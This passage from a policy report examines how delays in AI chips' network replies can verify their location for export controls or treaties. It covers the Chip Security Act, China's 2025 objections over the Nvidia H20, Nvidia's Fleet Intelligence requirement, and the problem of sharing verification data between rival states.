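kilometres away. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Light is about a third slower in glass fibre, so if the signal went through fibre all the way, the limit is about 100 kilometres. A careful verifier would still use 150, because a cheat could send part of the signal by radio, which travels through air at almost full speed.

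Real networks route messages indirectly and delay them, so the chip is normally much closer than the distance limit. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer. Congestion may therefore cause a false alarm about a chip that is where it should be, but it won't make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right place.

For example, a chip's owner may be allowed to use it in Singapore but not in China. Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal from a server in Singapore needs at least 13 milliseconds to reach a chip there and return. A faster reply rules out Hainan. But the check could not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. With servers in several places, each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must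 be where the circles overlap.

The time the chip takes to compose its answer also raises the calculated distance limit. If the chip needs one millisecond, the limit can't fall below 150 kilometres, however close the server is. The method is therefore better at identifying countries than buildings. A verifier could subtract the usual answering time, but that is risky because the operator might find a way to answer faster. If the verifier subtracts five milliseconds and the chip answers in one, the chip can be up to 600 kilometres beyond the calculated limit.

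The delay shows only that the device that answered is nearby. To check that the chip itself answered, the server asks for an attestation containing a new random number. Forwarding the number to a chip in another country would lengthen the delay. But a smuggler who copied the chip's secret key could load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would answer promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls protecting the key the main security issue.

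A chip that is off or disconnected sends no reply, so the verifier knows that the chip is unaccounted for but not where it is.

### A bill against smuggling

American interest in location checks comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken some there through other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls, but it has so few resources that it has found the smuggling almost impossible to stop, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

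In spring 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster wanted rules requiring that chips be tracked after sale and blocked from starting up without a proper export licence.

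On 15 May a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports. It concentrates on location. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, says that it forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes is weaker. It says only that the bill doesn't require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence would stop the chip from working outside a permitted area.)

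The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic visits by auditors would count as such a mechanism. So the department could satisfy the law without requiring any chip to send a signal. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an operator might move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

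Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes signals from the chips as the hardest option to evade. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found they were also the cheapest.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The only source for the account is therefore Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, though Nvidia's own software gives it some support.

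By July 2026 the bill was heading for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By November the Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed in early December to include it in the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as Congress has done every year for half a century.

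### The dispute over the H20

In summer 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China spoke of "serious security issues". In the translation quoted in *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the agency said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology".

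Nvidia replied in English and Chinese and urged US policymakers to drop proposals for hardware features that track or disable chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia noted that its GPUs are also used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems, and wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

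The Chinese suspicion had some basis. Months earlier, an American lawmaker had said that much of the technology needed for tracking was already in the chips, and had proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting. But the presence of parts that could support tracking does not prove that a chip is tracking anyone.

Nvidia's denial was also hard for China to check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. Ansari describes a proposal for off-switches that would each use fewer than 40,000 transistors, or less than one two-millionth of the number in an H100. A buyer could easily miss something that small, and a buyer who found one still couldn't rule out others.

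The regulator objected to a foreign supplier's control over machines that China uses. That objection would apply even if every Chinese buyer obeyed the export rules. A chip that reports its location to an American company may in effect report it to the American government, and the channel used to query the chip might also carry commands. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said ahead of a Senate hearing in December 2026 that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged". Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. Chinese officials could reasonably cite that plan as evidence that tracking leads to remote control.

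The dispute has since become more hostile. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry said American allegations of espionage involving Nvidia were unfounded and intended to smear Beijing. The unsigned Free Times article *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that China remains sceptical of Western verification technology and points to the 2025 episode.

### From an option to a requirement

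In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. The software can indicate which country a chip is in from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, according to Reuters reporting cited in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features. According to The Decoder, Nvidia presented it as a tool for managing the health and inventory of a customer's chips.

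At first, customers could choose whether to use the location check. Nvidia again denies in PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* that its GPUs contain "hardware tracking technology". The denial can be true, but it offers a worried buyer little reassurance, because a chip that can sign messages can be located without special tracking hardware.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia says the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. The software covered over 100,000 GPUs at the time, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips and fewer than the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person. It has not disclosed how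 it will enforce the requirement or what penalties will apply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Few of the data centres subject to this requirement are likely to be in China. The US government began allowing H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in early 2026, as Newsday reported, but Nvidia had stopped the sales by November. The checks are meant mainly to show that chips sold elsewhere have not been moved to China. A treaty verifier would also want to know about the chips that are in China.

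A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. Chinese companies have rented computing power in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train AI models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chips rented this way would pass the check because they are where their owners say they are.

### What the verifier learns besides location

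According to a summary in War on the Rocks, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to check whether a state is complying can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when states cannot monitor each other from outside and when permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same facilities.

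Vaynman and Tristan Volpe illustrate this with missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits may also learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a silo but, like a fermenter, can have both civilian and military uses.

A list of where a country's chips are would help a verifier count them, but it could also help an enemy choose targets in a war. Locating chips to within 150 kilometres probably adds little to that danger, because satellites can already photograph the largest data centres. A long record of the chips' replies to location checks could reveal more. If all the chips in a region stop answering for six hours, whoever collects the replies learns that something failed and how long the repair took. War on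 the Rocks warns that such patterns could show how reliable a country's computing is.

Fleet Intelligence also shows customers power use, how busy the chips are, memory traffic and the links between chips. Rahman and Tajdari used some of the same kinds of readings to tell training from other work. Such readings would be useful to both a treaty verifier and a rival's intelligence service. Nvidia's announcement mentions only identity and location in connection with audits, but a suspicious government would want proof that auditors receive nothing else.

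An article in War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", which means that the evidence of compliance must be separable from other information, and the inspected party must be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. A promise by inspectors to ignore the other information would not be enough. The article says it is still conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing can meet this standard against a rival state.

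Location is a promising case because the verifier only needs to know whether the chip is in the permitted area. The host of an authenticated seismic station can read each message before passing it on, but a chip's operator has less time, because every millisecond spent reading a reply adds 150 kilometres to the distance limit. The operator could use a simple filter to block any reply of the wrong length or format, and study copies afterwards. The signature scheme would also have to leave no room for hidden messages.

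Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2^20), so a verifier who could choose new servers and distances for each question might locate a chip more precisely than the treaty intended. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand.

### Making the check mutual

Under the Chip Security Act, the United States would check foreign buyers, but no other country could check American data centres. A mutual system would require chips in the United States to reply to servers that the Chinese government trusts. It would also have to cover Chinese chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). A check on Nvidia's products would cover none of them.

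China would also need a reason to trust the keys in American chips. Nvidia certifies those keys, and the US government might order it to certify duplicates. Ordinary computers at a declared site could then respond to location checks in place of chips that were somewhere else. China could do the same with Huawei. Each side would probably have to watch the other create the keys, or inspect enough chips in person to make this fraud risky.

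An open design, like the one proposed for the guarantee processor, would answer part of the Chinese objection. China could study the design, check sample chips against it and look for an off-switch itself instead of relying on Nvidia's word. Nvidia's complaint about "secret" back doors would also apply much less to a mechanism that everyone could examine.

The two sides could instead put the location check in a small separate device beside the GPU. This would be much easier to examine, and if it had no control over the GPU, nobody could use it to shut the GPU down. But the device would prove only its own location, so inspectors would have to seal it to the server and check the seal.

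Imposing the check first could make a mutual system harder to reach. In the Townhall article, a former congressman who opposes the bill notes that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Buyers who dislike location checks could similarly turn to Chinese chips. The risk is plausible, but Huawei's recent growth is weak evidence for it, because that growth came after Washington had restricted chip sales to China and before any law required location checks.

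An international body can take over checks that began as one supplier's condition. In the 1950s the United States supplied research reactors and fuel on condition that it could check their use, and in the 1960s it began handing those checks over to the IAEA. However, the buyers were mostly friendly countries that wanted American technology, and the United States was not asking its main rival to accept the checks.

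The seismic network avoids much of this difficulty. All member states receive its data, and analysts in Vienna and Norway could examine for themselves the signal behind the American accusation against China in 2026. A seismometer is also separate from the host's industrial equipment, and nobody can use it to shut down a factory, whereas a location check runs on the machine that the inspected party needs to compete with the verifier.

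Sharing all the data would work less well for chips than for nuclear test monitoring. Seismic recordings mostly show earthquakes, but a complete record of chip replies would show every member where a country's computing power is and when it fails. The parties could instead publish the check's design but share only the number of chips confirmed in each agreed area and the number that failed to answer.
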